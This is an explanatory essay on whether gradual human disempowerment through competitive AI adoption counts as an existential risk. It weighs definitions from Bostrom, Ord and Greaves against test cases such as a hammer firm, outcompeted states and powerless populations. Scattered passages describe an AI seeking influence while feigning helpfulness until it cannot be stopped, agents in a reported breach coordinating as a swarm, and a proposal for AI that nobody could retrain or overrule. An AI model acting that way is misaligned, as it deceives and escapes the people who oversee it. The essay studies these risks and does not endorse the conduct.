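# Does Losing Out to AI Adopters Count as an Existential Risk? How to Judge Gradual Disempowerment

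## The question and the terms it turns on

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and argued that the process could end in an existential catastrophe. Writers dispute the exact definition of that term, but it is roughly an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. Firms, states and individuals hand work and decisions to AI because it handles them well, and those that decline lose ground to those that accept. Unlike most warnings about AI, this one does not require a machine to rebel or a person to intend harm. Losing ground in this way is common in business and politics, but it is much less clear whether enough such losses could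 add up to a catastrophe for humanity as a whole.

*The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, an October 2026 CBS News article, describes an imaginary firm called Hammer Co., whose owner employs people to shape steel heads, fit handles, keep the books and find customers. A technology company then releases robots that make hammers far faster and AI agents that run the office with little oversight. The owner has known the workers' families for years and does not want to fire anyone. But a competitor buys the robots, and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner buys the robots too. Every other manufacturer faces the same choice in turn.

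The chain extends well beyond factories. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes company boards that reject their AI's advice and see the share price fall because the AI had the better strategy, and officials who no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Households have begun to delegate as well. Meta's assistant Muse can access a user's email, calendar and bank accounts, answer messages and make reservations, according to Fakti.bg's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*, which summarises an analysis by Ezra Klein for The New York Times. Suppose this continues for some years, until no firm can set a price, no ministry can pay out a pension and no household can deal with either unless AI does the work and makes most of the choices.

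It is unclear when, if ever, this became a risk to humanity's future. Buying the robots was an ordinary business decision, and people who need hammers benefit from cheap ones. The last human-run factory closed, but factories have been closing because of new machines for centuries. A ministry that cannot change its own systems is more worrying, though it could presumably hire people and learn. The danger may have begun only when nobody could go back, if it began at all. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, doubted that people living through such a process could tell, because there might be no distinct moment when everyone recognises that things have gone wrong, and for a while people really would be getting richer.

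### What the words mean

The chain depends on AI that replaces human labour and judgement, not just AI that assists them. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues have in mind systems that do both, across nearly all mental work, which would leave displaced workers without more complex jobs to move up to. Copying such a system would also take only computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years.

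How close existing systems come to this depends on the kind of work. In one study that Fakti.bg describes, the best system solved 98 percent of 50 difficult, unpublished problems in theoretical physics, for less than three dollars each. Running a ministry is very different, because its problems do not arrive neatly stated and a rare mistake can be very expensive. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the reliability of today's AI agents lags far behind their capability, and notes that the driverless-taxi company Waymo needed more than a decade of learning before it opened its fully driverless service to the public. So far, companies seem to be reassigning employees more than removing them. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles.

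Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to an economy or a state, where it means the degree to which that system gives people what they want. Their example is coffee. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer has money, mostly from their own work. An economy can be aligned in this sense without being just. The word also applies separately at each level, so every robot in the hammer factory may do exactly what Hammer Co. asks of it while the economy around the factory gives people less and less of what they want.

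An AI takeover, the best-known form of loss of control, happens when AI systems seize control against the wishes of the people they were meant to serve. In one route that Christiano described, developers train a system to perform well on some test. A system that seeks influence for itself will also perform well, because good performance gets it more influence, and it will keep looking helpful until people can no longer stop it. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu sees a preview of something like this in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, when AI agents that should have worked independently found ways to communicate and began to act as a swarm.

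Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The standard fear is a biological weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic blocked a request for help with a research proposal on mutations that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic conceded that such research could also lead to better vaccines. Whether a case counts as misuse depends on the purpose of the person asking, and the hammer story doesn't count because the people in it are trying to stay in business, not to cause harm.

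In that story, competitive pressure drives AI adoption, because firms, states and individuals that adopt AI displace those that do not. Basu explains this pressure with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory. For example, two hammer makers might both prefer to keep their staff. But each can win the other's customers by automating if the other does not, and must automate to survive if the other does. Both therefore automate, an outcome neither wanted. Basu applies the model to AI companies deciding how fast to build, and sees the same problem between countries, since China could surge ahead if the United States held back. Solving it takes an agreement that binds everybody, which is harder to get between states than between firms under one law.

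The model explains why adoption spreads, but it does not establish that the result is bad for people outside the game. The two hammer makers' customers, for example, have done fairly well so far.

### Four test cases

Hammer Co. becomes the outcompeted firm if its owner refuses to replace the staff with AI. A competitor that uses AI sells hammers for less, and within a few years Hammer Co.'s factory closes. The owner and workers lose their livelihood and their say in the trade, while the competitor stays in business and still has human owners and customers.

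The outcompeted state limits its use of AI in its army, ministries and economy. Its commanders decide more slowly than rival states' AI systems, and its industries sell less. Its citizens may keep full control of their government while that government decides less and less of what happens to the country, because richer and better-armed states can impose their terms.

The prosperous but powerless population is humanity as a whole, living comfortably on dividends, public transfers or a universal basic income. The shops are full and elections take place on schedule, but AI systems make most economic decisions and do most of the work of drafting and applying the law, and human labour earns almost none of the national income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off or grow richer but their share of influence shrinks.

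Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms, even though the economy may be just as rich. In this scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials because they can use them more profitably, and food and housing become unaffordable. Some pleasures might stay cheap, such as entertainment in virtual worlds full of AI characters.

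When the firm or the state loses, other people win, but in the two cases about whole populations there may be no human winner.

### Where the idea comes from

People worried about slow erosion before today's AI systems existed. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, which helped found the field, sorted the ways humanity's future could fail into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A whimper is a gradual but irrevocable drift that ends with the things people value gone or surviving only in traces. Bostrom was thinking of a distant civilisation of machine intelligences and human minds copied into computers. There, anyone who spends resources on an unproductive "hobby" falls behind those who spend everything on production, and much of what people now care about might turn out to be a hobby. He also distinguished two senses of "outcompeted": a group can hold a shrinking share of a growing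 total, or it can lose what it has until it dies out. The two population cases differ in much the same way.

In a March 2019 post, Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a whimper that could come much sooner. He started from the premise that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force run this way would reduce reported crime without necessarily reducing actual crime, and sufficiently powerful AI would widen the gap between what is measured and what people want everywhere. The second half of the post describes systems that seek influence and eventually take control. The post therefore covered both slow erosion and AI takeover, and Christiano thought the first could lead to the second.

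Two years later, the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch put competition at the centre of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In its main story, the "Production Web", companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and firms that do not adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another. Their board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it, and by the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually become too depleted for humans to survive. Critch retold the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up instead of dropping out, and reached the same ending each time. He took this to mean that the pressure to produce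 matters more than who takes which step. Because Critch chose the endings himself, their agreement does not make the outcome more probable, though the stories do make the path easier to picture.

In January 2025, Kulveit and his co-authors gave the idea its name and made the full argument. They extended the reasoning from companies to states and culture, and claimed that losses in each would worsen losses in the others. A version appeared that July in the proceedings of a leading conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, under the blunter title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. By October 2026 the idea had reached the general press. Klein presented it as a trade in which people receive cheap energy, new medicines and entertainment and give up their leading role in production, science and government. EconoTimes cautioned that the 2025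 paper describes a possible future rather than a measured outcome.

### One question in several parts

Asking whether gradual disempowerment counts as an existential risk means asking at least seven things at once.

| Part | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Definition | What has to happen before an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe? |
| Who loses | Does one firm or state lose, or do people everywhere? |
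| Mechanism | How does one loss lead to the next, and does the chain need a rebellious AI or a malicious person? |
| Severity | How much of what humanity's future could have been would go? |
| Permanence | Could people stop the process or reverse it? |
| Likelihood | How probable is it? |
| Use of the label | Does it help to call this an existential risk? |

People who answer "no" may do so for very different reasons. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons to think the problem is not pressing. One is that advanced AI, if it does not destroy us first, will help us solve the problem, which is a claim about likelihood and permanence. Another is that AI systems that are not scheming against people are very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, which is a claim about likelihood and mechanism. A third is that a disempowered humanity might have a future as good as any other, or nearly so. This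 is a claim about severity, and someone who holds it could still think disempowerment almost certain. The list also includes the objection that no good solutions exist, which may be a reason to work on something else but has no bearing on whether the risk is existential.

Someone who doubts one danger from AI need not doubt another. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times, dismisses the AI companies' doomsday arguments as science fiction, but the scenarios in that article, such as nuclear war and engineered disease, are sudden. Skorburg also doubts that an AI takeover is near, because AI agents are too unreliable to carry one out. He is more afraid that making them reliable will require rebuilding human work around them, so the unreliability that makes him doubt a takeover also leads him to expect the slower harm.

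Pessimists have two separate arguments that disempowerment would be permanent. Christiano, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), imagined that people had delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce would be strong enough to block any attempt to undo the arrangement. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, so nobody is left who can repair the system when it fails. Retraining might solve the problem Mitchell describes, but it would do little about Christiano's.

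People who agree on every fact about the prosperous but powerless population can still disagree about how severe its loss is, if some value control over the future in itself and others consider only how well people live. Kulveit and colleagues hold that humanity would suffer an enormous loss if it could no longer direct resources to ends it chooses, even if daily life got no worse than it is now. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions of "disempowerment" could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems run expertly on their behalf.

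## Choosing a definition of existential risk

Everyone who uses the term "existential catastrophe" would apply it to an asteroid that kills everyone. They would disagree about whether it applies to the prosperous but powerless population, partly because they mean different things by it. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research, describes several "waves" of research that define the key terms differently.

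An existential risk is a chance of an existential catastrophe, so all the definitions concern the outcome. The chance can be small, or can turn out never to have existed. Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people feared at the time that it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not have. To call disempowerment an existential risk, one therefore has to show that the outcome would be bad enough, but not that it is likely.

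### Extinction

The narrowest definition of an existential catastrophe is "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, like this wording because it is easy to understand, and they advise people to say "extinction risk" when that is what they mean. Under this definition, the case of the prosperous but powerless population is not an existential catastrophe, because its members are still alive. The case of the population priced out of necessities is one only if everyone dies and leaves no descendants.

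"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" argues that counting only extinction is too narrow, and its counterexample also applies to disempowerment. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming stops for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction-only definition, the eruption was the catastrophe, yet most of the damage came when the regime took control. Now replace the regime with AI systems that keep a powerless population comfortable for thousands of years before the same eruption. Someone who thinks these people lost most of their future when they lost control has the same reason to reject the definition, but someone who thinks they lived well can reply that the eruption was the disaster.

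In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) revises the extinction definition before rejecting it. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. It also wouldn't matter if our descendants evolved into a new biological species. The revised definition therefore counts the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, where "sentient" means capable of feeling. Oddly, if the AI systems that outbid people for necessities such as land and energy are sentient, the last human could starve and it would not count as an extinction.

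### Lost potential

Most writers want a definition that covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but lose nearly everything else. Bostrom's original definition, from 2002, covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached it by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Existential risks affect everyone and are "terminal", but a terminal outcome does not have to kill. His examples include a lifetime prison sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a people, because such outcomes "radically reduce their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". A Nazi-style regime that lasted only ten years would be horrible but "endurable" in his terms, because humanity could eventually recover.

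*Endgame Philosophy*, a critique of Bostrom, objects that he sets the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category. This is a fair warning against ignoring disasters that fall below the bar. But Bostrom's bar is whether humanity can recover, so a disaster can fall below it no matter how many people suffer.

The prison example is fairly close to the case of a prosperous but powerless population. A prisoner with good food, a large library and frequent visitors has still lost most of the life they would have chosen. The comparison holds only if the population wants something it cannot have. People who want nothing beyond their dividends and entertainment have not lost the life they aspire to, though others may have shaped those aspirations.

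Bostrom's "whimpers" come closer still, because competition can cause them. He thought the losers' share would only shrink if property were almost perfectly protected, but that they could die out if it were not. The prosperous but powerless population has this protection, while the population priced out of necessities either lacks it or owned too little for it to help.

Bostrom wrote that losing out in purely relative terms "may or may not qualify as a whimper", depending on how much potential was lost. He had a far more distant future in mind than Kulveit and colleagues did, but he left open nearly the same question they later tried to answer.

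In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) kept the basic idea but reworded the part about outcomes short of extinction as the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also replaced the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four new classes. These depend on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", the point at which its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

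- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches it, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

If AI-run businesses keep improving technology, both population cases belong under flawed realization, provided they count at all. "Dismally" means that humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix this later. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines replace biological intelligence but have no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy a very rich future. In another, there are vast numbers of very happy minds, but "some other crucial ingredient", which he does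 not name, is missing. Someone who thinks the ingredient is self-government could put the prosperous but powerless population in this category, even though its members are happy.

This makes the classification partly a value judgement, as Bostrom accepted. People can tell whether humanity has died out or stagnated without deciding whether that is bad, but identifying a flawed realization requires that judgement. He thought people would generally agree about some cases, such as a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. The population priced out of necessities looks similar, except that the AI-run businesses are using the technology, perhaps very productively.

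Whether the success of AI successors makes up for the human loss depends on what "humanity" means. Bostrom uses the word for all intelligent life that originated on Earth, because he sees no reason to think that what is valuable depends on belonging to a particular biological species. He even suggests that permanently preventing people from changing into something else might be an existential catastrophe. AI successors could therefore carry on humanity's potential if they had lives worth living or used what they inherited well.

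*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves notes that Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's longer phrase, though the word sounds narrower. A passage from Ord in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* makes clear that he did not mean to exclude the value of other animals or the environment.

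Ord lists three ways to lose that potential: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia. In the last of these, civilisation remains intact but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". That description is hard to apply to a world with full shops and good medicine. Bostrom's flawed realization fits such a world more easily, because he compares the future with what it could have been, and a pleasant world might still be a small fraction of that. Ord's general definition allows the same comparison, but his description of a dystopia suggests something bleaker.

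He also sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to *Dystopia*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, nobody wants an "undesired" dystopia, some people want an "enforced" one and most people want a "desired" one. The world of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is enforced. Competition can easily lead to an undesired dystopia. The two hammer makers both automated even though neither wanted the result, and a whole economy could presumably do the same. The population priced out of necessities would be living in an undesired dystopia if nobody could stop the process alone and no group could agree to stop it.

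The prosperous but powerless population is harder to classify, because many of its members might be delighted. Their approval would not rule out a dystopia, because it could be a desired one. Bostrom makes a similar point with a genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Everyone might agree on a wish and still choose a dismally flawed future that looked like the best one available.

### Expected value

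Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which requires a permanent loss of potential, is hard to apply when a small chance of recovery remains. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. The definition does not settle whether this is an existential catastrophe. Saying no seems wrong, because people have the same reasons to avoid this regime as to avoid one that is certain to last. But if the answer is yes and humanity then escapes, the loss was not permanent.

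They therefore count any event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is, and "value" means whatever people care about. Entering the regime is a catastrophe even if humanity later escapes, because it destroys most of the expected value. If humanity instead loses its chance of escape, that is a second catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost too.

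Greaves turned this idea into a formula, and discusses several versions of it. In simplified notation, an event is an existential catastrophe if:

E₁ − E₂ > α × (E₁ − E₀)

Here E₁ is the expected value before taking the event into account, and E₂ is the expected value if the event happens. E₀ is the expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. The left side is the loss the event causes, and the bracket on the right is the value that humanity's survival was expected to add. Subtracting E₀ leaves out value that doesn't depend on us, such as the happiness of aliens we never meet. The last term, α, is the fraction that counts as "large". Greaves suggests that either 90 or 50 percent would be reasonable.

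Suppose E₁ is 100, E₀ is 0, and AI systems now run the world, with a 99 percent chance that people never regain control. If people do regain it, the future is worth 100 again. If a future under AI control is worth only 5, E₂ is about 6, so the loss is about 94 and counts as a catastrophe under either threshold. If such a future is worth 60, the loss is about 40 and counts under neither. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. But two people can agree that disempowerment would almost certainly last forever and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe, because they value a future under AI control differently.

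Greaves argues that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value. If it meant the best future still possible, almost nothing would destroy humanity's potential, because some remote chance of recovery always remains. In a note, Ord considered defining potential as how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves objects that many of the scenarios people worry about are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to follow that policy.

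This objection is especially important for disempowerment by competition. Suppose governments could still take work back from AI if they all agreed to, but are very unlikely to agree. On the best-policy reading, humanity's potential is untouched because the best possible policy would still rescue everything, even though the expected value of humanity's future has already fallen a long way. The loss would count on that reading only once people had become too weak to take work back even by acting together.

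The expected-value approach has its own problem, which is that an event can cause only a small loss if everybody already expected it. Suppose a future in human hands is worth 100, a powerless one is worth 10 and extinction is worth 0. For someone who puts the chance of disempowerment at 10 percent, the future has an expected value of 91, and disempowerment would destroy 89 percent of it. For someone who puts the chance at 95 percent, the expected value is 14.5, and disempowerment would destroy only 31 percent. The pessimist would have to say that no existential catastrophe had happened, which can't be right. The sensible remedy is to judge the loss from a date when the outcome was still open. Greaves suggests something similar for catastrophes that have already happened.

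People may also mistake the discovery of a catastrophe for the catastrophe itself. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that only its inner circle knows to be permanent, while a resistance movement still hopes to overthrow it. If the public learned the truth, its expectations would collapse, but the discovery would not have caused the loss. Greaves therefore prefers to measure what an event would cause rather than what people would conclude from hearing of it. This distinction matters a great deal in a slow process. Suppose voters elect a government that promises to take the ministries back from AI, but the government finds that it cannot. Its failure might be the first clear sign of a loss that occurred years earlier.

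Greaves finally recommends the definition "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The word "permanent" excludes a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The torture could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, but it would leave the later future intact.

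### Four choices behind the verdict

The definitions overlap a good deal, and most of the disagreement about disempowerment comes down to four choices.

One choice is whose future counts. If any intelligent successor can carry on humanity's potential, judging either population case requires knowing something about the AI systems, such as whether they are conscious and what they do with their wealth. They might not even need to be conscious. Greaves points out that AI systems without feelings could take over, outlive humanity and still create large numbers of other beings with excellent lives. This need not be an existential catastrophe, even though no humans would remain.

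Someone who cares specifically about human beings will, with some reason, find this answer strange. Kulveit and colleagues worry about humans losing influence, not intelligent life in general. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition fits this concern most easily, because "value" can include a special attachment to humans. Bostrom's broad use of "humanity" fits it less well. Two people could therefore agree that humanity's future was lost, or that it was not, but mean different groups by "humanity".

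Anyone choosing a definition also has to decide whether it concerns the loss of life, value or control itself. If control is part of what makes a future good, losing it is a direct loss, but that loss alone is an existential catastrophe only if control makes up most of the value at stake. Control might instead matter as a means to a good future. Bostrom argues that, since people may be badly wrong about what is valuable, they should preserve their ability "to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". A powerless population could not correct the AI systems' mistakes about what makes a future good. On this view, losing control lowers the expected value of the future by an amount that depends on how well the AI systems steer it.

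Bostrom's paper contains two tests for existential risk, which can give different results for the prosperous but powerless population. His main definition concerns lost potential, and this population may have lost most of its potential. But he also presents existential risks on a chart, where they must cause "crushing" harm, meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. If quality of life means comfort, health and pleasure, the population has suffered no crushing harm. The difference is easy to miss because both tests give the same result for extinction and mass enslavement.

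A cautious person who is unsure whether control matters in itself still has grounds to count the prosperous but powerless population as a case of existential risk. Bostrom would count an outcome as an existential risk if people knew what was going to happen and reasonably judged that it might be existentially bad. Uncertainty about values can therefore make something a risk, just as uncertainty about facts can. This reasoning does not justify saying that the population's situation would certainly be a catastrophe.

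The size of the loss is also hard to judge, because humanity could lose more or less value than influence. If people keep only a tenth of the world's wealth but the total grows a hundredfold, they will have ten times as much as people have today and may live extremely well. But the relevant comparison is with what the future could have been, and they could still fall short of that. Losing 90 percent of its influence also doesn't necessarily mean that humanity has lost 90 percent of its future's value, since the AI systems might spend their share on things that people would have chosen anyway.

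The definitions also differ on whether the loss must be permanent. Suppose that people lose control to AI for two hundred years and then regain it with no lasting damage. Under Bostrom's definition, this was not an existential catastrophe, however bad those years were, but under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's it may well have been one if recovery looked unlikely at the start. They would call the recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", their term for an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future.

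A loss that fails one of these tests may still be very serious. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* distinguishes existential risks from global catastrophic risks, a much wider group that includes anything that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide. A century in which most people could not afford food would be a global catastrophe even if humanity later recovered completely.

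### Why "gradual" does not settle it

None of these definitions includes a condition about speed. Of the four classes in Bostrom's 2002 paper, only bangs have to be sudden, and whimpers are gradual by definition. His 2013 classes don't mention pace. Ord's three kinds of catastrophe depend on the kind of future people end up with, not on how long it takes to get there.

A slow process makes it unclear what to count as the event. Suppose that the future starts with an expected value of 100 and that each of ten steps removes 8 points. Perhaps firms automate management in one step and ministries automate the drafting of laws in another. No single step destroys half the value, so someone who examines the steps separately will not find a catastrophe, even though together they destroy 80 points. One of the versions that Greaves discusses compares expected value at an earlier and a later time, with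 no limit on how far apart the two may be, so the whole process can count as one catastrophe.

It would be just as misleading to blame everything on one early step. Greaves considers a definition based on what actually happens afterwards. Under that definition, helping someone across the road could count as an existential catastrophe if it led, through an unpredictable chain of events, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. One hammer maker's purchase of robots could count for the same reason. A definition based on expected value gives a more plausible answer, because a single purchase hardly changes anyone's reasonable expectations about humanity's future, while a worldwide shift of work and decisions to AI could change them a great deal.

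So slowness doesn't rule out disempowerment as an existential risk under any definition here. Nor is it evidence that disempowerment is one, since languages and religions have disappeared gradually without ending humanity's prospects.

### The two populations under each definition

Greaves's recommended definition is the most useful for judging disempowerment. It can cover cases where a small chance of recovery remains, it excludes brief disasters, and it can apply to a whole process if we treat that process as a single event. But it depends on estimates that nobody can make with much confidence. Bostrom's definition gives similar answers in most cases and is easier to state.

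The table applies each definition to the two population cases. "Needs facts" means the answer depends on facts the case description leaves out. If the answer also depends on what makes a future good, more facts won't be enough to settle it.

| Definition | Prosperous but powerless population | Population priced out of necessities |
|---|---|---|
| End of our descendants' existence | No, since people survive. | Needs facts: does anyone survive, and do AI systems count as descendants? |
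| Premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth | No, since people survive. | Needs facts: does anyone survive, and are the AI systems sentient? |
| Bostrom: permanent and drastic loss of potential | Needs facts: what do the AI systems do with the future, and can people regain control? Also depends on how much control matters. | Needs facts: do the AI systems achieve much of value, and can people recover? |
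| Ord: destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Needs facts: as for Bostrom. Hard to call a dystopia if life is good. | Yes, if the situation is permanent and AI successors add little of value. Needs facts on both. |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord: loss of a large fraction of expected value | Needs facts: how good is the future likely to be, and how likely is recovery? Also depends on how much control matters. | Yes, if recovery is unlikely and AI successors add little of value. Needs facts on both. |
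| Greaves: the same loss, but permanent | Needs facts: as for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and does the loss last? | Needs facts: as for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and does the loss last? |

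## When only a firm or a state loses

If Hammer Co. goes bankrupt, its owner can truthfully say that AI was an existential threat to the company. A president can say the same about a country that a better-armed neighbour is about to absorb. In both cases, "existential" means that one organisation may cease to exist. The end of one organisation is an existential catastrophe for humanity only if the damage spreads.

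### The outcompeted firm

Most of what Hammer Co. had ends up with someone else. A buyer takes the building and the forges, the workers look for other jobs, and customers get their hammers from the competitor. A few things disappear, perhaps including a way of fitting handles that nobody else used. But people still know how to make hammers, and they could start another human-staffed company if enough customers would pay its prices.

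Businesses also close often. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that only 34.7 percent of the private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013 were still operating ten years later. In the first year, 20.4 percent closed. An establishment is usually a single location (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2010), so when a chain shuts one shop, that counts as a closure even though the firm survives.

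Over a longer period, surviving businesses take on much of the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* covers a group of about 569,000 establishments, of which about 102,000 were left in March 2017. The average size of those still open rose from 9.1 workers in 1995 to 22.7 in 2017. Although 82 percent of the establishments had closed, the group still employed 56 percent as many people as at the start, and other businesses had opened in the meantime.

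A firm being outcompeted is therefore not an existential catastrophe under any of the definitions. The statistics support this, but they come from an economy in which the businesses that replaced failed ones also had to hire people. They are much weaker evidence about an economy in which the replacements hire almost nobody.

### The outcompeted state

A country is harder to replace than a hammer factory, because its citizens can't simply move to another country and it may be the only thing protecting their property, language or lives.

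However, half the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of political scientist Tanisha Fazal's *State Death*, but states have rarely disappeared since 1945. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* uses broader criteria and counts 363 states over that period. There were 134 in 1816, and the number fell until 1912 as states joined others, merged or lost wars. It has grown since 1945.

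These endings varied widely. Bavaria joined the new German Empire in 1871 and kept its king. Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country by 1795, and it did not regain independence until 1918. Humanity survived all of these losses, and its population has grown roughly eightfold since 1816.

The base rate of state death is only a partial guide to the fate of an outcompeted state, which could lose its influence without dying. The states that do die may also be unusually exposed. Fazal (2004) argued in *State Death in the International System* that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially vulnerable. The low rate of state death since 1945 may also depend on norms against conquest that a large military advantage would strain.

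The loss of a country is still a serious matter. Conquest can kill a large part of a population. The survivors may live in poverty under rulers they cannot remove, and they may never have the future they hoped for.

The loss is too limited in scope to be an existential catastrophe. A country of 80 million people has about 1 percent of the world's population. Suppose humanity's future has an expected value of 100, and the country's share is proportional to its population. If the country loses everything and nobody else is affected, the loss is about 1, far below the threshold of 50 or 90 that Greaves suggested. A disaster that ruins 80 million lives is still among the worst things that could happen, and governments have ample reason to prevent it without calling it existential.

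A state that adopts AI slowly will not necessarily lose. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it to a marathon. Early adopters benefit first, but they also suffer the accidents and disruption that AI causes. If that harm is severe, a country that adopted later and managed the risks better could overtake them. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, so they show only that this could happen.

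### States without frontier AI

Much of the recent work on states that fall behind concerns "middle powers". Scholars have never agreed on a definition of the term, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, but in AI policy it usually means advanced economies other than the United States and China. Those two countries develop nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. They also control about 90 percent of the computing power used for it, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

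In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses that had built them into their work stopped mid-task. International users regained the more widely used model on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that even this short interruption demonstrated other countries' dependence on American models, which until then had been theoretical. A state could be cut off from the best defensive systems while its attackers still had access to something nearly as good.

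Most of these states can't realistically build a frontier model at home. The cost of training one has grown by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and money alone doesn't buy the leading laboratories' experience. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a more modest portfolio. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can run capable models for sensitive work on computers it controls. These could be open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so anyone with enough computing power can run them.

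The result would be a fallback that falls short of equality. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, which the evaluators ran with safeguards disabled, succeeded six or seven times in ten.

A middle power can also ally with one of the leaders. Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as a valued partner of the United States and "not a vassal state", because it traded capital, energy and location for access to American AI. As part of the deal, it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is more pessimistic and calls such an alliance the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a great-power war. Even then, the smaller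 country has no recourse if the patron later ignores its sovereignty. Both descriptions could be right at different times, since capital and energy may give the smaller country less leverage once the patron is far ahead.

Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, wants middle powers to bargain while they still have something the United States needs. They supply chips and chipmaking equipment, and could threaten to sell them to China instead. If that leverage runs out, his backup is to insist that any superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) refuse to help its owner crush other countries. Citizens of the middle powers might then have little economic weight in the world but still be very rich and free.

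Davidson acknowledges a serious problem with this backup. The promise would bind only if the United States could not retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI system. The smaller countries would be safe from conquest, but only because nobody, including the Americans, could overrule the AI. This remedy for the outcompeted state could therefore help create the prosperous but powerless population.

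### How a local loss could reach everyone

There are three main routes by which a loss for one firm or state could become a loss for humanity.

One is that refusal becomes impossible. If every firm that keeps human staff closes, and every state that limits AI loses its independence or gives in, all the survivors will have adopted AI. The fate of Hammer Co. then matters mostly as a warning to other owners.

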